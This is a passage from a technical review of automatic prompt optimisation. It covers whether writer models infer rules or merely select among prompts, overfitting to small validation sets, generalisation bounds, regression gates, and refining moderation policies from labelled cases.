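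In the long runs, Melcer and colleagues put the loop through the same 30 examples ten times, with five trials per dataset. The training score was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When the labels were consistently wrong, the loop never learned to reproduce them. A neural network trained by gradients would normally keep improving on such a small set until it had memorised the labels, whether or not they were correct.

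This is good evidence that the loop doesn't memorise, but weaker evidence that it can't infer a rule. The random labels in two of the tasks followed no rule, so a prompt could reproduce them only by listing the answers. Only the GPQA labels followed a short rule, which was to choose the option after the right one. A fairer test of inference would use wrong labels that all follow a simple, visible convention. Melcer and colleagues also acknowledge that scores rose over many steps in a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, and suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt.

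One of their best prompts for Web of Lies raised accuracy with a false rule. Some of the puzzles have no definite answer, so "unknown" is correct for them, but the follower answered "unknown" far too often. In this run the writer received another model's verdicts instead of the labels. That model wrongly judged that a puzzle with an undetermined part had a full solution. The writer inferred that these puzzles always have definite answers and instructed the follower never to accept "unknown" too early. This raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct. When the writer received true labels, it usually wrote softer and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first, but the follower often gave up anyway.

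Melcer and colleagues repeated this setup with more trials to see why validation had helped. Checking one new version per step was not significantly better than accepting every version, but choosing the best of five was. The benefit therefore seems to have come more from having several candidates to choose from, which fits selection, than from blocking bad rewrites. An older study, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024), similarly found that on most tasks, generating rewordings of a prompt after one or two rounds of reflection beat the best result of continued reflection.

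### Hiding the examples from the writer

In comparing nine kinds of evidence, Zhou and Cheng directly tested whether the writer needs to see examples. In one version, the writer saw only the current instruction and a description of the task. It wrote five candidates, and the program tested each on three examples before scoring the best in full. In the matching version, the writer also saw a random mix of the follower's successes and failures.

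| What the writer saw | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | +12.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Random mix | +13.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| Failures only | +33.7 | +7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +8.0 |

The writer that saw no examples did slightly better on average than the one that saw a random mix, as expected if the gains come from selection. When the three-example test was also removed, so that the writer's first usable candidate went straight to full scoring, the average gain fell to 1.4 points. The failures-only row is evidence for inference, but without LiveBench-Math its average gain would be 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the version without examples.

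The scores are noisy enough that one strategy, which kept the seed prompt on GPQA, still "gained" 1.1 points when Zhou and Cheng measured it again. The writer without examples also had some help from the task description, which for LiveBench-Math mentions option letters and three-digit integers. The large failures-only gain on that dataset could come from fixing practical faults that the description doesn't reveal, such as answers that run past the output limit, which the scorer counted as failures. Zhou and Cheng suggest instead that the writer found reusable ways of reasoning, but say their data do not establish this.

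Giving the writer more detail about individual examples may not help either. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, told the writer which questions each revision had fixed and which it had broken. In an exploratory comparison, this reduced the number of answers that changed between versions but did not improve test accuracy.

### A fault the writer never found

If the writer relies on what it already knows, it should miss faults that it doesn't expect. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found such a fault in a seed prompt supplied with GEPA. The prompt asked for the final answer before the working, so the follower had to answer before it had done any reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 23.81% with this prompt and 85.59% when the researchers put the working first.

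GEPA made the faulty prompt worse, and accuracy fell to 13.50%. The writer, Qwen3-8B, was shown the follower's answers with the fields in the wrong order, but it kept attributing the errors to the reasoning. Its revisions told the follower to work step by step, verify each calculation and explain its reasoning in detail before answering, but left the answer field first. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, accuracy was 23.43%, and that model never identified the field order as the problem either. Since GEPA keeps the seed in its pool, the prompt it returned must have scored at least as well as the seed on the selection examples, so the drop on the test set also reflects poor selection among bad prompts.

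The proposed repair, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model names several possible causes of the failures, mostly from a list of common faults that the researchers wrote by hand. Another model writes a separate revision for each cause, and the program keeps the revision that helps most on a small batch. The search occasionally restarts from a blank prompt. VISTA reached 87.57% when it started from the faulty seed.

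Most of that recovery came from the list. Adding restarts to GEPA raised its score only to 15.69%, testing several revisions at once brought it to 20.17%, and adding the list took it to 79.98%. VISTA without the list scored 22.97%. The experiment therefore shows that people can supply a diagnosis the writer lacks, but not that a better-organised search would have found the fault without their help.

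A stronger writer can recover from some bad seeds. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) started seven tasks from deliberately weak prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and follower. On GSM8K, GEPA rose from 32.6% to 96.8%, while MIPROv2, which drafts its instructions without reading the follower's errors, reached only 37.2%. The gap suggests that reading errors can help a great deal when something specific is wrong. But on a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, MIPROv2 beat GEPA by 74.4% to 68.6%. Recovery also depends on the follower. With the same writer but Qwen3 32B as the follower, GEPA reached only about 35% on GSM8K, while the paper's own method reached 91.4%.

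### When a score can pick out a better prompt

Selection works only if some of the writer's prompts really are better and the measurements are precise enough to show it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, work out when this holds. Suppose the writer produces N prompts and the follower answers one question M times with each. If prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ, the expected variance of the measured scores is

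$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M}+d$$

Here v is the average of pₙ(1 − pₙ) across the prompts, and d is the variance of their true success rates. The first term comes from chance in the answers and the second from real differences between the prompts. For two prompts with true success rates of 50% and 60%, the real differences contribute 0.0025. With one answer per prompt, chance contributes 0.1225, which is 49 times as much. Sampling more answers shrinks the part due to chance, but it can't create differences between prompts that all work equally well.

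Gao and colleagues compared the differences between prompts with chance variation, using a small Qwen3 model. The differences between prompts were larger than chance variation on IFBench and smaller on AIME competition mathematics. In line with this, GEPA raised IFBench accuracy from 35.0% to 39.1%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 46.9%, against 47.0% without optimisation.

Their own method trains the writer by reinforcement learning and leaves the follower fixed. The writer receives a fixed request for a good prompt for instruction following or competition mathematics, and never sees a training question or its answer. The labels influence it only through scores. On IFBench the method reached 39.5%, about the same as GEPA, whose writer reads examples. This is strong evidence that selection by score is enough for this kind of task.

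Training this writer on all 30 questions from AIME 2024 gave no useful gain, because different prompts worked best on different questions and the differences cancelled out in the average. Gao and colleagues then picked two questions on which prompts differed most. Training on those two raised AIME 2025 accuracy to 54.0% and AIME 2026 accuracy from 54.4% to 62.2%. Two questions can't teach a model much mathematics, and the winning prompt contained none. It instructed the follower to write down all its raw thinking, including doubts and dead ends, whereas GEPA's prompt contained notes on particular geometry problems. The two questions seem to have helped by making it easier to distinguish better prompts from worse ones. The choice of questions mattered, since another pair gave 50.1% and a single question lowered the score to 45.0%. On IFBench, where one good prompt tends to help with most questions,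 cutting the training set made the results worse.

Some apparent gains come from luck in the measurement alone. If k candidates are no better than the seed and a program scores them all on n questions, the best will still appear to win by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference from the seed on individual questions. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared real gains with this estimate and with simulations in which no candidate was better. For GEPA on HotpotQA, with nine candidates and 100 questions, the formula gives 3.8 points and the simulated median was 2.6. The actual validation gain was 1.3 points, and it became a loss of 0.8 on the test set. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA gained 6.0 points with three candidates, more than 95% of the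 simulations produced, and most of that gain held on the test set. This was the prompt with the strict rules for boxed answers, so the improvement was real, but a writer could have known such rules without studying the labels.

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tested a version of GEPA on a wider range of tasks, using both single agents and teams of agents that pass messages to each other. Scores rose by an average of 4.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools, 3.7 on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. Bai and Shi think optimisation works better when an agent's individual steps are explicit and easy to check, such as naming the right function. One exception is fixing real software faults, which has clear tests but got 2 points worse on average.

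Teams were harder to improve than single agents. Across the nine tasks, a single agent gained 4.2 points on average, while the four ways of organising a team ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.3. In a separate comparison on two tasks, the average change fell from a gain of 2.4 points with two agents to a loss of 2.1 with ten. A better prompt for one agent may do little for the final answer if other agents overwrite its work, which makes the score less useful for choosing between prompts. Individual results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, but the largest gain was on a tool-calling test whose scores all move in steps of four points. That would fit a test set of only 25 cases, in which a 24-point gain means six more correct.

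### Labels that carry a convention

Most of these experiments use tasks whose rules a capable model has already learned in training. Its training data includes thousands of mathematics solutions and plenty of advice on following instructions, so it can write a decent prompt without using any labels. But labels sometimes contain information that isn't available anywhere else. Suppose the shop's staff had marked the message about the dented box and the working kettle as urgent, because the manufacturer had just recalled that kettle. General knowledge of customer service wouldn't lead a writer to that rule. Sampling more rewrites would hardly help, because the score can only select a rule that some candidate contains. The writer would have to see the label, and probably several like it, to tell whether the kettle or the dent was the reason.

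*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses an extreme case of this kind. Two models play a game in which one has to identify an object such as "zjvx" from the other's message, which might be "ggmmgmgmmmmm". GEPA's writer sees which messages succeeded. The models can't tell from prior knowledge what such a string means, so they can agree on a code only through what happens in the game.

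Ordinary annotation also depends on local conventions. *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling texts according to a researcher's codebook, can optimise its prompts on a small set of expert labels. One of its optimisers writes rules that each define the boundary of a label. Two careful coders may draw that boundary in different places, and CALICO measures agreement with each coder separately. Records of past audits can also contain conventions that no manual mentions. In the financial tagging experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the notes helped only when labels were available, which is some direct evidence that labels matter more for this kind of task.

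HotpotQA may be a milder case, because its scorer accepts only one short form of each answer. In the comparison by Zhou and Cheng, both strategies that never showed the writer an example kept the seed prompt on this dataset. The three strategies that improved on the seed prompt, by 2.7 to 7.8 points, all showed examples at least some of the time, but four others that showed examples found nothing better.

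Selection is therefore best suited to tasks where the follower needs general advice that the writer can already give, such as competition mathematics and standard instruction following. Inference is necessary when the right answer depends on somebody's private rule, although few controlled experiments have tested how well a writer can recover one. Many practical tasks probably need both. A developer can test whether the writer is learning from the examples by running the loop again with the same scoring budget but with the examples hidden from the writer. If the result is just as good, further labels will be more useful for choosing between prompts than for explaining errors to the writer.

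## Overfitting to the training examples

The generalisation gap, the drop in score from the examples used for optimisation to new ones, can have three causes.

Guidance can contain rules that fit only a single training example. The shop's staff decided that the message about a dented box and a working kettle could wait. A writer could match that decision by adding the rule "Answer No if the customer mentions a kettle." The rule gives the right answer for that message, but it would also wrongly answer No to a customer whose kettle had caught fire.

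The program can also pick a version that scored well partly by luck. When it scores many versions on one validation set, the one with the top score often happens to suit those examples. Its wording may be sound, but its score is too high to predict how well it will do on other examples.

Guidance can also work on cases like those in the training data and fail when the cases change. "Answer Yes if an order is about to leave" works for a shop that posts parcels, but it is little help once the shop starts selling downloads. A test set of old messages would expose the kettle rule and correct the lucky winner's score, but it would miss this third weakness because none of the old messages is about a download.

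### How lucky a winner can be

Suppose a program scores ten prompts on 50 validation examples, and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 88.7%. On a fresh test, it would score around 80%. Giummarra and colleagues estimated such gains with the rule of thumb √(2 ln k), where k is the number of prompts. For ten prompts, this gives 2.15 instead of 1.54, because it is an upper limit that overstates the effect when there are few candidates.

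The figure of 8.7 points assumes that the ten scores err independently. In practice the program tests every prompt on the same 50 examples. If that sample happens to contain many easy messages, all ten scores rise together, and the rise gives no prompt an advantage over the others. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts can produce a lucky winner. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts with true accuracy a, the expected inflation is

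$$c_k\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where c_k is the average maximum of k independent standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten.

Suppose every prompt gets the same 70% of cases right and the same 10% wrong. On the other 20%, the prompts differ, and each is right half the time. Accuracy is still 80%, but ρ is now about 0.69 and the inflation falls to 4.9 points. Rewrites of a single seed prompt probably agree on most cases, so the lower figure is likely closer to the inflation in a real search.

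The number of examples matters more than the number of candidates. Increasing the candidates from ten to 80 raises c_k only from 1.54 to 2.43, while increasing the examples from 50 to 300 cuts the inflation in the worked example above from 4.9 points to 2.0. The inflation also shrinks if one candidate really is much better than the rest, because it will then win mostly on merit.

### What theory can guarantee

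A generalisation bound is a guarantee that a prompt's true error exceeds its measured error by no more than a stated amount, except with a small probability δ. The simplest kind covers a finite set of prompts. If the set has |P| members, R is the error rate over all cases and R̂ is the error rate on n examples, then for every prompt in the set

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|P| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

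The guarantee holds for all the prompts in the set at once, so it also holds for whichever one the search returns. If ten prompts are written before anyone looks at the 100 examples, the excess error is at most 16 points, with 95% confidence.

If the set instead contains every possible 200-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln|P| is 200 × ln 50,000, or about 2,164, and the limit is 329 points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is useless. Lowering the limit to 10 points would require about 108,000 labelled examples.

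This way of counting gives a random string of word pieces the same weight as a sensible instruction, though a language model would almost never write the random string. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") allow unequal weights. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over texts, called a prior, without looking at the examples used to measure the error. The penalty for a prompt p is then −ln P(p) instead of ln|P|, where P(p) is the prior probability of p. Prompts that are likely under the prior have small penalties.

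Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, took their prior from a language model. Earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues had done the same, but its tight bounds relied on much larger datasets. Madras and colleagues' idea was to put a short text in front of the prompt when calculating its probability. Their informative text explains that what follows is a prompt for detecting hate speech, which makes such prompts more likely and their penalty smaller. For a single prompt, the bound they give is

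$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{2\hat{R}B} + 2B, \qquad B = \frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

They ran Pryzant and colleagues' optimiser with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of online comments. In most runs, the optimiser minimised this bound instead of the error alone. The table shows three of the resulting prompts, with bounds at 90% confidence.

| Prompt | Text before the prompt | −ln P(p) | Measured error | Test error | Bound | Bound if n were 160 |
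|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long definition of hate speech, optimised for accuracy | Informative | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 1.630 | 0.953 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 0.882 | 0.734 |
| "Is this hate speech?" | Informative | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The informative text lowered the guaranteed error from 88.2% to 46.8%, although part of that improvement came from testing the winning prompt on more examples. The published figures also omit the factor of 2 in the formula's last term, which would raise the 46.8% to 61%. The omission matters little because the formula simplifies a tighter inequality that gives about 37%.

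The bound guarantees at most 47% error for a prompt whose real error is about 11%, and Madras and colleagues accept that it is too loose to rely on by itself. It does explain why a search over so many possible texts can still generalise, since only a tiny fraction of those texts are at all likely. The long definition also fits the theory, because it had the lowest measured error and the largest gap, while the four-word question had no gap. This comparison is only suggestive, since the 95% confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

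The formula also implies that an unusual rule needs more evidence, even if the rule is right. For example, a product recall might make messages about kettles urgent. A prompt that includes this rule is an unlikely text, so it has a large penalty and takes more labelled examples to justify.

### Gaps on cases of the same kind

Mitra and Mahmud measured how much a writer can gain by seeing the test answers. The task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. When the writer saw 30 training examples but not the test cases, two rounds of revision raised correct answers from 44 to 47 out of 64 (68.8% to 73.4%). When the writer received the test cases as feedback, the prompt got 61 right (95.3%). They ran each version only once, but a difference of 14 answers is much larger than ordinary noise.

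A prompt can therefore hold a good deal of information about particular cases. The hearsay labels were correct, so the writer could fit many of them with sensible legal distinctions. That may be why this result differs from the textual-gradients study by Melcer and colleagues, in which a loop never learned to reproduce wrong labels.

In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud kept the test cases out of the optimisation process. Across 17 runs that returned a revised prompt, the score rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. The prompt writer saw validation cases from the second round onwards, so writing details of those cases into the prompt and selecting prompts that scored well by chance could both have contributed to the gap.

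One of those runs shows how misleading a small validation set can be. On the hearsay task, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the follower, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but test accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 73.5%, or one more correct answer. Most of the validation gain, 16 of the 20 points, came in the first round, before the writer had seen any validation cases, so it can't have come from encoding them. Chance is a better explanation, since the validation set had only 25 cases, each worth four points.

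The prompt from that run looks general, and a developer reading it would have had no reason to suspect that it would hardly help. It sets out six steps, such as asking whether someone made the statement out of court and what it is meant to prove. The writer's instructions also banned reusing the stories in the examples. When Mitra and Mahmud searched their 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences copied from the data, they found only a stock mathematical phrase and a True/False template.

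In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) tested a version of GEPA with GPT-4o-mini as the follower and 30 training problems. With the resulting prompts, the model solved 34.0% of 50 hard arithmetic problems, averaged over five runs, compared with 62.4% with the seed prompt. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, arguing that with only 30 examples, a few similar failures can dominate the writer's reflection.

The training scores don't support overfitting very well as an explanation. In the one run for which Singh lists them, accuracy on the training problems rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, so the optimised prompt did poorly on those problems too. The seed prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems but 62.4% on the test, which is odd. Either the training problems were much harder, or the program ran or scored the prompt differently in the two cases. Singh's table also includes training scores of 41.7%,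 flagged as needing verification because no number of right answers out of 30 gives that percentage.

On logic puzzles in the same study, GEPA and the seed prompt both scored 79.2%. Singh's own optimiser, which also rewards short prompts, reached 46.4% on the arithmetic problems, still well below the seed prompt. A fixed prompt written for arithmetic reached 70.0% without optimisation. Whatever caused GEPA's drop, it makes sense to try a good handwritten prompt first and compare the optimised version with it.

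Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, studied hospital discharge summaries and found almost no gap in agreement between the notes used to revise the prompts and other notes. Murin wrote three prompts for filling in the same form, including 17 fields that record whether a note affirms something, denies it or doesn't mention it. An automatic loop then revised the prompt that disagreed most with the other two, and after two rounds the disagreements it targeted had fallen from 547 to 75. Murin measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.70 on the 150 notes used for revision, 0.70 on 150 others set aside and used once, and 0.65 on 5,000 further notes.

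That is reassuring about agreement, but it doesn't show accuracy, because three prompts can agree on a wrong answer and Murin had no human labels to check them against. The loop also had few chances to overfit. It changed one prompt twice, and the program discarded any rewrite that altered the form's fields or permitted values. The median is less sensitive to any damage from the loop because it includes comparisons between the two prompts that the loop never changed.

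Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's test scores with its best validation scores and found smaller gaps than for optimisers that add worked examples to the prompt. An earlier study had found that worked examples generalised better. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the results differ because newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output. They plot the gaps but don't give the figures. In two of their six tasks, the test problems also differ from the earlier ones: IFBench tests constraints that don't appear in the training or validation sets, and AIME tests problems from a later year. A difference in difficulty could therefore hide overfitting or be mistaken for it.

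### When the cases change

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, deliberately tested prompts on a changed task. For a new range of cases D′, they define the gap as

$$\Delta(p; D') = L_{D'}(p) - L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

where L is the average loss, a number that is higher for worse answers. In their terms, a prompt overfits when optimisation lowers the training loss and widens this gap. That definition covers some harmless results as well. If accuracy rises by ten points on the training cases and by four on the new ones, the gap has widened by six, but the prompt has improved on both.

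In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the longest prompts lost accuracy on the new cases. They used TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt in response to a model's criticism, much as Pryzant and colleagues' method does. The training puzzles involved working out the order of three objects, or who held which of three objects after a series of swaps. The new puzzles had seven objects. The table shows the results for TextGrad and for TextReg, their own method, over 12 rounds of revision.

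| Round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad: prompt length in tokens | 41 | 246 | 264 | 289 | 351 |
| TextGrad: accuracy with seven objects | 42.0% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 39.8% |
| TextReg: prompt length in tokens | 41 | 135 | 139 | 152 | 160 |
| TextReg: accuracy with seven objects | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.0% |

On new puzzles with three objects, TextGrad's final prompts scored 92.2% on ordering and 89.8% on swaps, compared with 91.0% and 84.5% for the seed. An ordinary test set would therefore have shown an improvement.

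Fu and colleagues changed the follower model as well as the number of objects. They optimised the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and tested them mainly on other models. On the seven-object swaps, TextReg beat TextGrad by 10.3 points when Llama-3-8B was the test model, but by only 3.2 points when Llama-3-8B was also the follower during optimisation. Much of the 10.3-point lead may therefore come from how well the prompts suit an unfamiliar follower, and less from the extra objects.

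### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how many examples they used, what counted as new and what they measured.

| Experiment | Examples used to write or choose | New cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, test cases withheld | 30 | 64 from the same collection | 68.8% before, 73.4% after |
| Hearsay, test cases shown | 30, plus the 64 test cases | None | 95.3% after |
| Arithmetic in MAGE | 30 | 50 from the same collection | 62.4% before, 34.0% after |
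| Discharge summaries | 150 | 150 from the same collection | Agreement of 0.70 on both sets |
| GEPA's six tasks | 90 to 450 per task | 30 to 300 per task, of a different kind in two tasks | Smaller gaps than with worked examples |
| TextGrad on object puzzles | 150 per task | Harder puzzles and different followers | 42.0% before, 39.8% after |

Most of these results are consistent with each other when the new cases come from the same source. Chance affects scores less as the validation set grows, so a loop that chooses between prompts on 300 examples should have a much smaller generalisation gap than one that uses 25. The clinical loop was unlikely to produce a large gap because it revised one prompt only twice. The drop in MAGE is the exception, and its training scores suggest that something other than a generalisation gap was involved.

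A larger sample won't help in the same way when the test cases differ from the training cases. If every training puzzle has three objects, adding a thousand more will give a more precise score for three-object puzzles but no information about puzzles with seven. Small gaps between training and test scores, when both sets come from the same source, are therefore compatible with the losses that Fu and colleagues found.

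Overfitting does no harm if there will be no new cases. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave GEPA the same programming tasks for both feedback and selection, so that it could tailor its work to them. The tasks were to write efficient code for an AMD chip, and the score measured how fully the code used the chip's vector hardware. GPT-4o averaged 4.3% when it revised its code up to ten times without GEPA. A single GEPA prompt for all the tasks raised this to 26.9%, and picking the best code found for each task during the search gave 30.5%.

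### Separate data and regression gates

The simplest protection is to keep the validation examples away from the writer, because it can't encode cases it has never seen. This also tightens the theoretical bound on excess error. If the writer proposes ten prompts without any information from the validation set, the bound has to cover only those ten, and with 100 examples it falls from 329 points to 16. Using validation scores to choose which prompt to revise next does leak some information to the writer, but far less than showing it the examples.

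Using separate sets for feedback and validation leaves fewer labelled examples for each, which is a problem for someone with only 100. Reflection needs only a few examples at a time, but choosing between similar prompts needs many, which is a good reason to make the validation set larger. Agrawal and colleagues did this on three tasks, with 150 examples for feedback and 300 for selection.

A gate can stop a bad edit before later edits build on it. Mitra and Mahmud didn't use one, and in their experiments outside general knowledge questions, six of 20 revisions lowered validation accuracy. The simplest gate accepts an edit only if the average validation score rises, but it will still accept many edits that don't help. In the earlier example of 50 cases, where prompts differ on ten, an edited prompt no better than the original would still score higher about 41% of the time.

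An average gain can also hide many new errors. On multiple-choice questions in six subjects, the revised prompts that Mitra and Mahmud tested with GPT-4o-mini corrected 31 answers and broke 23, a net gain of only eight answers out of 393. A regression gate like the one at LinkedIn would count the 23 new errors because it checks individual cases. It needs some tolerance, because answers can change by chance. When Mitra and Mahmud ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 test cases, one result changed, whereas an edited prompt changed ten. A gate that rejected every edit with a single new error would sometimes reject an edit because of chance variation.

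### Penalties on length and narrow rules

Long prompts have more room for rules about single cases, so one remedy is to penalise length. Fu and colleagues tested such a penalty with TextGrad and compared it with TextReg, which also tries to detect narrow rules. TextReg labels each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also records how often similar corrections have come up. If a rewrite makes the prompt narrower or more than 20% longer, TextReg sends it back to be shortened or generalised.

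The comparison covered the five- and seven-object versions of both puzzles, with four followers. Plain TextGrad averaged 53.3%, TextGrad with the length penalty 55.5% and TextReg 60.2%. TextReg made about twice as many writer calls as plain TextGrad, so Fu and colleagues also gave TextGrad a similar number of calls by letting it choose among eight rewrites at each step, without regard to length or generality. This version reached 57.9%, so having more rewrites to choose from could account for up to two-thirds of TextReg's advantage over plain TextGrad. On fresh three-object puzzles, the original task, TextReg scored 0.7 points below TextGrad on ordering and 3.8 points below on swaps.

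A narrow rule can be correct. Fu and colleagues, for example, contrast an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables with the broader advice to list every item before counting. If the people who labelled the data treated tomatoes as vegetables, the follower needs the narrow rule. Deleting it would make the prompt look more general but lead to wrong answers. The record of repeated corrections is a better guide to which rules to keep than narrowness alone, because it can distinguish a convention that several labels support from a patch for one odd case.

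### Compression

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRACE, an optimiser that lets a prompt grow and compresses it when progress stops. GRACE shows the writer model three failures and three successes at a time and accepts a revision only if the average validation score rises. After five rejections in a row, it has the writer model merge repeated points and replace specific instructions with general ones. Revision then continues from the shorter prompt.

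One task used to test GRACE was to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Three accepted edits raised the validation score from 89.3% to 94.6%. Further edits added details about conditional clauses and who was speaking, but the score fell to 92.9% and then 91.1%, so GRACE rejected them. It then compressed the prompt to one short instruction, which also scored 94.6%, so the details it removed were evidently unnecessary. A later revision of the short version reached 96.4%. The other score changes are weak evidence, because the scores fit a set of 56 cases, on which each step up or down is one answer.

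With DeepSeek-V3 as the follower, GRACE had the best score on 10 of 11 tasks and tied on the other. It generated at most 80 prompts per task, compared with about 300 for the other optimisers. With either the gate or the compression step removed, scores on a question-sorting task rose early and then plateaued. Shi and colleagues ran this test only on that task, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes on others. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from better generalisation, since compression gives a stalled search a fresh start too.

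### A test set used once

Every remedy that relies on a validation set makes that set less reliable with repeated use. An optimiser that checks 80 revisions against the same cases has 80 chances to find one that scores well on them by luck. The final score has to come from a test set that was not used to choose between revisions.

Murin did not change the prompts after looking at the held-out notes, and Mitra and Mahmud tested only the seed prompt and the prompt that the loop returned. Other studies are less strict. Shi and colleagues ran the prompts with the highest validation scores on the test set and reported the best test result. They did this for every optimiser, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but picking the best result makes all the scores somewhat too high. Mitra and Mahmud point out that one round of revision in Trace2Policy, a system that turns experts' decisions into written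 rules, used errors from the held-out cases.

If a developer dislikes a test result and runs the optimiser again, the test set has become a validation set, and the next test needs new cases. Some of those cases should come from a later period or a different source, so that the test also covers changes in the inputs. For example, the shop could label a week of messages from after it started selling downloads.

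## Decision policies refined from labelled cases

The loops described so far treat the labels as correct and change the text until the follower's answers match them. A written policy needs more care because people rely on it too. Staff learn their work from it, managers compare and approve new versions, and a customer who loses a case may want to know which rule decided it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early loop for such documents, in which experts worked out what each disagreement between the model and the labels meant.

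In OpenAI's method, experts write a policy and label a small "golden set" of examples by it. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts can ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity behind the difference and clarify the wording. They repeat these steps until the policy seems good enough. For large volumes, they can then fine-tune a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours, but warned that the model's judgments could carry biases from its training, so people still had to check the results.

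### Bad rules, ambiguous rules and bad labels

Suppose the shop adopts its second revision as a policy, so a message is urgent if a day's delay would make the problem harder to fix. A customer writes, "Tracking says delivered, but there is no parcel here." The follower answers Yes, but the staff label is No. The rule may be bad and need an exception, if the staff know that such parcels nearly always turn up the next day. The rule may be ambiguous, since two careful people could disagree about whether a day's delay makes a lost parcel harder to find. Or the label may be incorrect because somebody clicked the wrong button.

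Each of the three situations counts as one error in the score, and an automatic loop can respond only by changing the text. If the label is wrong, the loop may write the labeller's mistake into the policy.

Some recent projects check labels against the policy before using them. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation rules for posts with images and text, keeps a case only if the policy and the evidence both support its label. It also tests whether models can distinguish cases the policy settles from cases it leaves open. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model that labels content under a given policy, compared two sets of labels and reviewed only the samples on which they differed. This saves a lot of work but misses any mistake that appears in both sets.

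Reviewing only disagreements is riskier when one side is the model under test. If experts recheck only the labels that the follower failed to match, every label they change to the follower's answer turns an error into a success. They never recheck wrong labels that the follower matched, so its measured accuracy can rise but not fall. A fairer review would also include a random sample of cases where the follower matched the label.

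Disagreement between models can show which rules are ambiguous. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several models label the same utterances. Experts then give general guidance on telling apart the pairs of labels that the models most often confuse, and a model uses their answers to revise the codebook. One answer can therefore settle many cases, but the method will probably miss a rule that all the models misread in the same way.

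A vague rule may also cause no disagreement. As *CoPE* explains, a model can apply "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" fairly well from general ideas of what is offensive, without relying on the policy's wording. Contradictory policies give the same content different labels, so the model has to use the wording to get both right. Anyone with a policy can run a similar check by reversing one rule and seeing whether the follower's decisions change.

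### Models that read a policy at run time

An ordinary moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind them, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models that instead take the policy as input along with the content, and return a verdict and their reasoning. A games forum, for example, could give them its own rule about posts on cheating and later change the rule without retraining them.

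The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to match experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. The tool learned from the labels how to apply a policy in general, and it gets the specific rules from each new policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the policy much as for human moderators, with definitions, criteria and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", asks for a clear order of precedence between rules, and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 worked best. That seriously limits a loop that adds a rule for every error. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offers ready-made policies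 in this format that developers can use as prompts.

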